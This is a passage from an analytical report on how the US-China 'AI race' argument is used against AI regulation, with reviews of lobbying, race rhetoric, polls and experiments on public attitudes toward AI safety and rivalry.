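In the first invented example, if racing also adds half a point to the chance of a nuclear war as bad as losing control, the limit drops from 5 to 4 (10 / 2.5). Rendall and colleagues acknowledge two reasons to think such a war is unlikely: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research.

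Political slogans seldom mention more than one of these quantities. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Babin (2026) urged America to do "whatever it takes" to win, without setting a level of danger at which it should stop. The table shows how accepting each slogan would change a listener's comparison.

| Slogan | Speaker | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whoever wins AI, wins" | Donald Trump | Raises D | The Straits Times |
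| "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." | JD Vance, US vice president | Raises D | Arbel and Tokson |
| "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" | Senator Ted Cruz | Raises Δq, by making rules seem costly | Abiri |
| "They're not gonna slow down on anything" | Scott Jennings | Keeps Δq high, by ruling out a joint slowdown | Townhall |
| "whatever it takes" | Representative Brian Babin | Drops Δp × L from the comparison | Babin |
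| "The robots are not going to be taking over the world" | Donald Trump | Sets Δp to zero | The Straits Times |
| "a race toward a brick wall" | Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson | Raises Δp | Arbel and Tokson |

Slogans that raise D or Δq can make people accept a danger they still believe is real. Trump, by contrast, denies the danger in his line about robots, as he does in his "hoax" remark.

The comparison also includes only two options, racing and slowing down alone. If both countries slowed down, China's chance of winning might hardly change while the chance of losing control fell. An agreement to slow down would need inspections that both governments trusted, and Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They think joint research on safety could succeed even if broader agreements fail. People who hear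 only about a race are unlikely to consider a joint slowdown or joint safety research.

### Uses against regulation in the United States

Technology companies used the argument before ChatGPT. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. Abiri reports that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

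Transformer describes several later campaigns. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said a rush into uncoordinated state laws would help China.

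OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every policy proposal, including a request for looser copyright rules on training data. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation also cited China, but the ban did not become law.

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development, arguing that China would overtake the United States (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). A group backed by technology figures paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat, according to Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*.

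AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* found the race argument in debates on competition law and data privacy, and in calls for more government support for AI. Companies can therefore cite the rivalry with China to ask for both fewer rules and more public money. In 2017 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. Transformer reports that one official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

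Critics of the race argument have interests too. Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. It is also hard to tell how often the argument changed a decision. Trump gave China as his reason for dropping the May order, but a politician who already dislikes regulation may cite China simply because it is the most persuasive reason.

Race language can also support restrictions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy moved from preventing the misuse of AI in general to stopping China from reaching AGI first, a shift that led to sweeping controls on technology exports in October 2022. Anthropic has supported such controls. Someone who believes the US is in a race with China may favour strict rules on selling chips to China but loose rules on building AI at home.

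### China's version

Abiri finds a similar pattern in Beijing. A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required blanket licensing before companies offered a service and held them to an accuracy standard that Abiri calls unrealistic. The final version dropped both but kept the security assessments and the demand that content reflect "core socialist values".

The changes were narrower than the deregulation that American companies have sought, and rivalry may not explain them all. Officials may have dropped an accuracy standard simply because no company could meet it. Chinese policymakers deliberate in private, so Abiri has to infer their reasons from speeches and successive drafts.

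Each government can also use the other's position as an excuse, citing it as proof that restraint would be foolish, which is what Abiri's title refers to. American officials reject a global pause, arguing that authoritarian countries would ignore it, while China's government warns against any international framework that might contain its progress.

### Studies of race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race, like an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's ambitions and companies' competition for researchers. When they wrote the paper in 2017, the danger was mostly a prediction. The lobbying since then supports their concern about governance, though it can't show how much safety work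 companies would have done without the race.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed the metaphors in 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample included committee hearings, speeches by political leaders and social media comments. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a race, whereas campaigners and academics used many competing metaphors.

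In Stone's account, the race metaphor assumes that there is a valuable prize and that the contest has already begun. Rules then exist to keep the contest fair, and nobody asks whether it should happen at all. The public's role is to cheer for a national champion. Safety tests become checkpoints along the course, so a company can welcome them while still treating the race as inevitable.

Stone also thinks campaigners accidentally push people towards the industry's view. They often use the language of war, with threats, battles and front lines, but don't agree on an enemy. Many people distrust technology companies but don't consider them evil enough to be the enemy in a war, so they settle on a foreign power such as China, and then want their own country's companies to win.

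This explanation of how a warning could backfire is plausible, but Stone did not test it. The study can show which metaphors people used, but social media comments may come from unusually engaged readers. Some people may also have worried about China before they heard any campaigner. Researchers could test the explanation by giving randomly assigned groups the same warning with or without military metaphors, then asking whether they wanted their country to race.

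Other critics look at how talk of an AI race portrays the rival. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney examined American media coverage from 2017 to 2023 and argued that it revived the "Yellow Peril", an old racist fear of Asian people overrunning the West. One commentator traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and to the "docility" of its citizens. A US general suggested that American military AI would be more ethical because the United States has a "Judeo-Christian" foundation.

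Portraying the Chinese as a hostile civilisation, rather than as people living under a particular government, makes their victory seem worse and an agreement with them seem impossible. Some speakers go further and treat war as already under way. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes a Palantir executive who told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

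McInerney links this language to harm to Asian Americans. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japan for job losses in the car industry, two men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative against economic espionage, and 88% of the people it charged were of Chinese heritage.

McInerney chose the examples for close reading, so they don't show how common such language is. People can also fear the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance without being prejudiced against Chinese people, many of whom are its victims. A speaker can argue for competing with China by describing what its government does, without mentioning Confucius.

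## What polls and experiments show about the China race argument

The race argument has influenced politicians, but that doesn't show it persuades the public. Pollsters often ask Americans about AI and China but rarely compare the effects of different messages. The most direct experiment on this dates from 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

### An experiment with arms-race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for a report that came out in January 2019. One chapter, the Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes the experiment. Everyone first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. The control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one further message:

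- The pro-national message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a national security official, who compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush out military AI that they didn't understand or couldn't control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
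- The common-humanity message gave the same warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He feared that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but thought researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The shares below come from the weighted answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*.

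| Message | People | Agree on military AI | Disagree on military AI | Agree on cooperation | Disagree on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Pro-national | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The pro-national message had no detectable effect on agreement with either statement, but the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% interval for the change in agreement with military spending runs from a fall of roughly 8 points to a rise of roughly 5.

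The control group also read about an arms race, so the comparison shows whether strong race language has more effect than mild race language. Race language may have affected all four groups before they answered the questions. A control group that read nothing about China would have provided a better test.

Zhang and Dafoe reported that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military spending by 27%. This doesn't mean 27 percentage points, since the share who agreed fell by only 3 points and the share who disagreed rose by 6. The figure matches the relative fall in the average score. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) explains that the researchers replaced each "don't know" with the overall average answer. On that basis the control group averaged about 0.613 and the war-risk group about 0.446:

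(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 27%

Such a percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of less than 5%. The change is about 4% of the scale's range, similar to the effect of Palm and colleagues' benefits article on support for AI development.

The common-humanity message contained the same warning about weapons that nobody can control, yet it left support for military spending unchanged, so the warning alone can't explain the fall. Musk's mention of a world war may have frightened people, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have reassured them. The fall may also be due to chance, because the researchers made six comparisons and the one significant difference was only a little larger than its margin of error.

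Few respondents treated the two statements as rival policies, although they sound like it. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* gives a correlation of −0.05 between the answers, so a person's view on military AI barely predicted their view on cooperation. The correlation was −0.12 in the war-risk group. Zhang and Dafoe took this as a sign that these readers were more likely to see a conflict between the policies, but groups of this size could differ that much by chance.

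The experiment measured support for military spending and for diplomacy. Nobody asked respondents how likely they thought a loss of control was, or whether companies should keep developing civilian AI despite that risk. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether race language makes people accept the risk.

Americans may respond more to news about what a rival is doing than to an appeal to stay ahead. A 2018 Brookings survey reported that support for AI in warfare rises if adversaries are developing it. But people have an obvious reason to want a weapon that an opponent has. That reason applies less directly to a chatbot or a system that designs drugs.

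More recent randomised studies of rivalry over AI come from China. For the United States, the newer evidence consists mostly of polls.

### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025 researchers at RAND, an institute that does much of its work for the US government, asked 2,000 adults how important it was that their country "be the world leader in AI development and use". On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. When asked how concerned they were about China becoming the leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more.

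RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a "must-win" contest. The survey doesn't support that conclusion. People can call leadership important without being willing to give up anything for it, but they would give up other things for a contest their country must win, and RAND didn't ask what they would give up. RAND paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so no client had an obvious stake in the answer.

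In June 2026, Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). It found that 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The 43% is lower than RAND's 72% mostly because the two organisations used different cutoffs. Including "somewhat important" would raise Pew's figure to 77%.

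Pew also asked which country was more advanced in AI. Only 12% said the United States, while 36% said China, 18% said the two were level and 33% weren't sure. The strongest public models are American. Zhang and Dafoe's earlier survey found a similar misjudgement, with 53% of those asked about China rating its AI research as above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% of those asked about the United States.

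A politician who warns that safety rules would make America lose its lead is therefore talking to an audience that mostly doesn't think America has a lead. Some listeners may conclude that the country has to hurry, and others that it has already fallen behind and survived. None of these polls shows which reaction is more common.

In the September 2026 survey by CBS News and YouGov, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and most expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. But they also wanted AI development to slow down, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. CBS has no evident stake in AI policy, though as a broadcaster it has an incentive to report surprising results.

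*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor article, describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, an advocacy coalition of creative organisations. AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. The coalition represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it gains if politicians conclude that voters care more about copyright than about China.

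People can support both guardrails and beating China, so the greater popularity of guardrails doesn't mean that people chose one over the other, as the headline suggests. If 90% of people like bread and 80% like butter, most people like both.

### How people can want to lead and slow down

The RAND survey shows that many of the same individuals hold both views. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, analysed another of its questions, about whether a responsible organisation should oversee the most capable AI systems and monitor them for safety. On the importance of this, 48% chose 10 out of 10 and 78% chose 6 or more. Since 72% gave American leadership at least a 6, the two groups must overlap:

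72% + 78% − 100% = 50%

At least half of American adults therefore rated both goals at 6 or higher, and the real share is probably larger. More people gave the top score to monitoring than to leadership.

When also asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, more respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who picked another option, more than half chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership were somewhat more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to say that oversight was unnecessary. Few people rejected oversight, so that last estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't suggest that fear of China makes people reject it.

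Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar openness to cooperation in their seven-country conjoint experiment, in which respondents slightly preferred international to national rules on AI.

Wanting to develop AI "faster than China" can be compatible with wanting to "slow down," because the first wish concerns relative speed and the second concerns America's own speed. Suppose American AI improves by 10 units a year and Chinese AI by 7. If the United States slows to 8, it satisfies both wishes. If Chinese AI improves by 9 instead, slowing to 8 satisfies only the second wish, unless China slows too. Many people who want both may be assuming an agreement with China, or they may not have thought about what China would do.

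Age differences also suggest that people can fear AI and still want the US to lead in it. In the Pew survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. The oldest group was the most likely to hold each view, but these are averages from two different surveys, so they don't show that the same people hold both. Still, the pattern would be surprising if worry usually turned people against the race.

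A forced choice can't record that someone wants both goals. The table shows an invented electorate of 100 voters.

| View | Voters | Answer to a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wants safety and leadership, safety slightly more | 55 | Safety |
| Wants safety and leadership, leadership slightly more | 15 | Leadership |
| Wants only safety | 20 | Safety |
| Wants only leadership | 10 | Leadership |

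When forced to choose, 75 of the 100 voters pick safety and 25 pick beating China, so a campaigner could truthfully report that three-quarters of voters put safety first. Another campaigner could just as truthfully report that 80 of the 100 want their country to lead. Anyone who combined the two headlines would wrongly conclude that the public is confused.

The figure of 75 also doesn't show how firm the majority is. The 55 voters who lean slightly towards safety might change their answer after one alarming report about China, or after learning that the safety rule would delay AI by five years. If they cared far more about safety than about leadership, they would be much harder to persuade, but a forced-choice poll would record the same answers.

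Separate ratings of each goal, such as AP-NORC's, have the opposite weakness of leaving out the trade-off.

### Making people choose

Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, has asked about this trade-off more than once. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the firm's survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it.

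Swartz also cites a February survey of 1,741 voters, separate from the April one. In it, 70% thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and more expected a change for the worse (43%) than for the better (25%). These figures may help explain why voters want rules, but they don't measure what voters would sacrifice to get them.

In March 2025, Change Research had asked 2,299 voters about a milder downside, that stricter rules might make American companies less competitive globally. A majority still preferred the rules. A majority also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Because the survey asked about the goals separately as well as against each other, it could show that the people who chose safety weren't indifferent to China.

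Other forced-choice questions require respondents to give up much less in exchange for caution. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach that would manage the risks of AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China". Fox has a largely conservative audience, but a Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together. The question stated no drawback to the careful option, so respondents who believed that careful development would also keep America ahead could choose it without giving up anything.

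In another Fox News poll in May 2026, the comparison did not include China. Voters thought protecting the public interest should take priority over promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

A June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, found that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first, TIME reported. The poll made the careful option more attractive by including in it a policy of keeping back tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Voters who feared China could therefore have chosen caution because of that fear.

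Polls don't always produce results that help their sponsors. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against rivals such as China, worked with Gallup on a 2025 survey. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant reducing those rules. The question's wording included slower development as a consequence of keeping the rules, but not the possibility of China taking the lead.

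A March 2026 poll question set American dominance against jobs rather than safety. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 58% wanted the government to prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits. Only 20% preferred incentives so that "America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if companies profited while eliminating American jobs. Few people would find the second option appealing as written. Blue Rose tests which messages raise support for Democrats, and this wording suits a party looking for a populist message.

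Caution gets less support when a poll question presents a Chinese lead as a possible result of regulation. The Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes polls by Scott Rasmussen, asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk: limited regulation of AI companies, or strict regulation "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Of those voters, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% weren't sure.

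An older poll had the opposite result. In May 2024, the research firm Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if that let countries such as China take the lead. More chose the frontier (43%) than responsible development (35%), according to Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2024). In the report's foreword, the director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urges policymakers to build public support for keeping America on course in the race.

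| Choice | Stated price of caution | For caution | For speed or leadership | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules, or develop AI as fast as possible | Slower development | 80% | 9% | Vigers and Lall |
| Careful or rapid development | None | About 80% | About 20% | Fox News |
| Help workers, or outcompete the world | Lower company profits | 58% | 20% | Blue Rose Research |
| Limited or strict regulation as the bigger risk | China might take the lead | 43% | 33% | Napolitan News Service |
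| Responsible development, or staying at the frontier | Countries such as China take the lead | 35% | 43% | Public First |

Caution leads by 71 points when the stated downside is slower development and by 10 when it is a possible Chinese lead, but trails by 8 when that lead is presented as a consequence people must accept. This is the best sign in American polling that the race argument has some force. Listeners who believe rules would let China win face the choice posed in the last two questions, while those who think rules would only slow development face the choice in the first.

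The polls differ in too many other ways to show how much the China argument sways people. They surveyed different people between 2024 and 2026, as Americans became more worried about AI. Their wording also differed. "Responsible development" is vaguer than "safety rules", and asking which risk is bigger isn't quite the same as asking what the government should do. Change Research's April survey also found that a majority supported stricter rules even if China took the lead, so mentioning China doesn't always persuade most people to reject caution.

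A pollster could settle the matter cheaply by asking everyone the same question about safety rules, but randomly ending it with either "even if AI develops more slowly" or "even if China takes the lead". Any difference in answers beyond chance would then come from the mention of a Chinese lead. With 1,000 people in each group, the poll would probably detect a gap of 6 percentage points or more.

### China as a reason for rules

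Voters who worry about China don't necessarily want less regulation. A Human Artistry Campaign poll in July 2025 found that 80% of Donald Trump voters feared that adversaries such as China were using American content to train their AI, and 84% wanted companies to pay market rates for songs, photos and writing, according to Mediaite's *Poll*. The campaign could use the first result to argue for copyright protection, whereas OpenAI cited China to ask for looser copyright rules.

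In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, the measures that Republicans supported more than Democrats did were those about security and foreign rivals. These included export controls on AI (72% of Republicans against 61% of Democrats) and government testing of the most capable models for national security risks (65% against 56%). Companies would do much the same work for these tests as for other proposed safety tests, but the survey question presented the testing as defence of the country.

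The institute's 2024 poll also asked what America should do with its advantage. Half of voters wanted to use it to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The first option resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety, but it aims to prevent superintelligence rather than build it more carefully. Respondents didn't have to address the difficulty of enforcing these restrictions on China.

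### Experiments on rivalry in China

The clearest evidence that talk of rivalry can make people accept a risk comes from China. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) ran a randomised online experiment with Chinese internet users. They reminded some participants of US-China competition in AI and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, then asked participants how willing they were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government.

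The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies. Because the researchers assigned the reminders at random and registered the study in advance, this is good evidence of cause and effect. The evidence seems firmer for companies than for the government, which the abstract includes in its closing sentence but not in its main statement of results.

The effect was stronger among men and people with a university education, which led Lee and colleagues to think nationalism explains it. This explanation is less certain because the researchers could randomly assign a reminder but not a person's sex, education or patriotism. Men and graduates may differ from other participants in many ways, including how closely they follow technology news.

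The reminders also strengthened people's belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI. Participants may therefore have concluded that sharing data would do more good than they had thought, without feeling any more nationalistic. In the inequality that compares racing with slowing down, that conclusion corresponds to a higher Δq, the amount by which racing reduces a rival's chance of victory.

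Giving up some privacy is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a chance of extinction. Participants could also picture what would happen to their data and decide for themselves whether to share it, whereas losing control of AI would affect everyone, including people who refused the risk. The experiment shows that rivalry can change how people weigh a personal sacrifice against a national benefit, but the effect might not carry over to a different kind of danger. People may also be less willing to share their data outside a survey.

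*One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a study from the University of Hong Kong, examines how people, presumably in mainland China, feel about the AI systems themselves. It focuses on techno-nationalism, the habit of judging technology by the country it comes from. Its three parts support different kinds of conclusion.

The first part analyses social media discussions about a domestic hardware company under foreign sanctions, a well-known foreign AI agent and a celebrated domestic one. People carried stories of victimhood from the sanctions into discussion of the foreign system, while they talked about the domestic system in terms of breakthroughs and national pride. This shows an association between the stories and people's judgements of the AI systems, but people who already disliked the foreign system may have cited the sanctions to justify their view.

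The second part is a preregistered survey experiment in which signals of a foreign threat lowered positive feelings towards the foreign AI system. In the third, participants judged an AI model that the researchers attributed to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community, while keeping its performance constant. The researchers conclude that people judge AI by the country it represents as well as by what it can do.

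Its results suggest that a threat doesn't make people like AI more in general. The same nationalist feeling can make them reject a foreign system and embrace a domestic one, so a single question about whether AI is good or bad could miss both changes. If Americans react the same way, race language might make them trust American companies more without changing their overall opinion of AI. That would matter for loss of control, because engineers' ability to shut down their own system doesn't depend on which country they built it in.

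However, people can have reasons other than prejudice to care where a model comes from. A foreign company may have to hand over users' data to its government, even if its model performs identically to a domestic one. To separate such concerns from national feeling, researchers would need to ask participants about their beliefs about data and security as well as their feelings toward the countries involved.

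### Perceived risk and support for military AI

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) report that, contrary to their expectation, people who saw more danger in AI were less reluctant to give it to armies. The January 2026 survey covered 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Respondents considered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, one system advised a human, one acted with a human involved in the decision, and one acted alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the system became more independent. In every country, people were least willing to accept AI that used lethal force on its own.

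Belief in the benefits of AI was the best predictor of support across the six uses, followed by hawkishness, a general willingness to use military force. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support fully autonomous killing, but this objection had little connection with views on the other uses. People who perceived more risk tended to be more supportive.

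Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. These people would reason that if AI is dangerous, it is dangerous in an enemy's hands, so their own army should have it too. The race argument uses the same reasoning. If so, a warning about AI could increase support for a military build-up among people who picture a foreign government using it.

But the survey measured opinions at one time and did not try to change anyone's view of risk, so the result is a correlation that could have other explanations. People who believe AI is very powerful may rate it as both more dangerous and more useful to an army, without either opinion causing the other. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which would raise their scores for both risk and support. Causation could also run the other way, if people who already favour strong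 armed forces pay more attention to what AI could do in a war.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it. A person can consistently want strict limits on AI at home and a strong military AI programme to deter other countries, much as many people support both gun laws and an army.

People who read Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk message, which described military AI escaping control, became slightly less favourable to military spending. This is a reason for caution about the idea that warnings feed an arms race. Because the experiment varied the message at random, it is better evidence of a warning's effect than a correlation is, although it took place in one country eight years earlier. The difference may lie in what people feared. Someone who has just read that the race could start a war has a reason to want it stopped, while someone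 who worries about AI in general may be thinking of what China, Russia or a terrorist group would do with the technology.

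## Warnings of catastrophe as a competing message

People who hear that AI will cure cancer or beat China have often also heard that it might kill everyone. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Most experiments on optimistic messages leave such news out.

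A warning about AI could outweigh a message about its benefits. Palm and colleagues' article on the benefits of AI raised support for further development by 0.24 points, while their article on everyday risks lowered it by 0.67. If the effects simply added up, someone who read both would support development 0.43 points less than someone who read neither.

The two messages' effects don't always add up this way. Readers may trust one article more than the other, or decide that the experts disagree and ignore both. In 2020, Bingaman and colleagues showed people a hopeful sentence and a frightening one together, and their support for AI was close to the control group's.

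### Whether catastrophe stories distract from present harms

Some critics think warnings of extinction do harm by taking attention that biased software, misinformation and job losses deserve. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the science journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into two steps: talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment, and those effects draw attention away from present harms. Either step can fail. The release of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and a company that attracts more money can still face questions about bias. According to the paper, a warning could still distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

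Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people, all with hypotheses registered in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants either read five headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or read nothing.

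In the first experiment, the researchers asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms, which mixes up what AI could do with what it will do. They later asked separately whether AI is capable of causing a harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table compares readers of the existential-risk headlines with the control group. The p-values allow for the large number of hypotheses tested.

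| Opinion | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
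| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would have a significant impact | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If catastrophe stories distracted people, the changes for immediate harms would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in June. The unadjusted p-value for June (0.45) implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments therefore do not rule out a slight distraction, contrary to the paper's title, but a large one is unlikely.

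Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 out of 10 can rate extinction only two points higher.

Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about each harm, but distraction can also affect which harms people prioritize. A reader could still believe that biased software does serious damage but talk about it less. No group read about both catastrophe and benefits, so the experiments can't show which message prevails when people hear both. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

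Warnings of catastrophe could still distract institutions even if they don't distract readers. A regulator with ten inspectors has to decide how many work on extinction risk and how many on bias, while a reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

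### Wording and substance

Many warnings describe AI in human terms, as a thing that thinks, wants and decides. Critics suspect that this anthropomorphic language misleads people about what AI can do. Hou and colleagues tested whether it changes the opinions of 815 Americans with no background in computer science.

The researchers edited published articles into two versions. In the first, they made the AI system the one acting and used verbs normally used for people. In the second, they used more mechanical verbs or presented the system as a tool. For example, the first version of one article said that nobody fully understands how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "think and make the decisions they do", while the second said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

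Four groups read neutral explanations in one of two versions. Two groups read about large language models and two about recommendation systems, which suggest what to buy or watch. A fifth group read about the dangers of AI. Everyone read seven or eight pages and answered nine comprehension questions, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. Participants gave their opinions before and after reading, between January and May 2026.

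Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | an effect)

A Bayes factor of 8 means that the data are eight times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. The researchers counted values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes. The factors were 7.1 for losing control of AI, 8.0 for the effectiveness of safety testing and 8.2 for AI's impact on society. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers.

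These figures depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. They assumed a small but meaningful effect would be about an eighth of the scale's width. When they assumed half that, the evidence for no effect weakened. It was also weaker for large language models alone, where the result on losing control was inconclusive (1.9). The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect of describing AI in human terms, but not against a small one.

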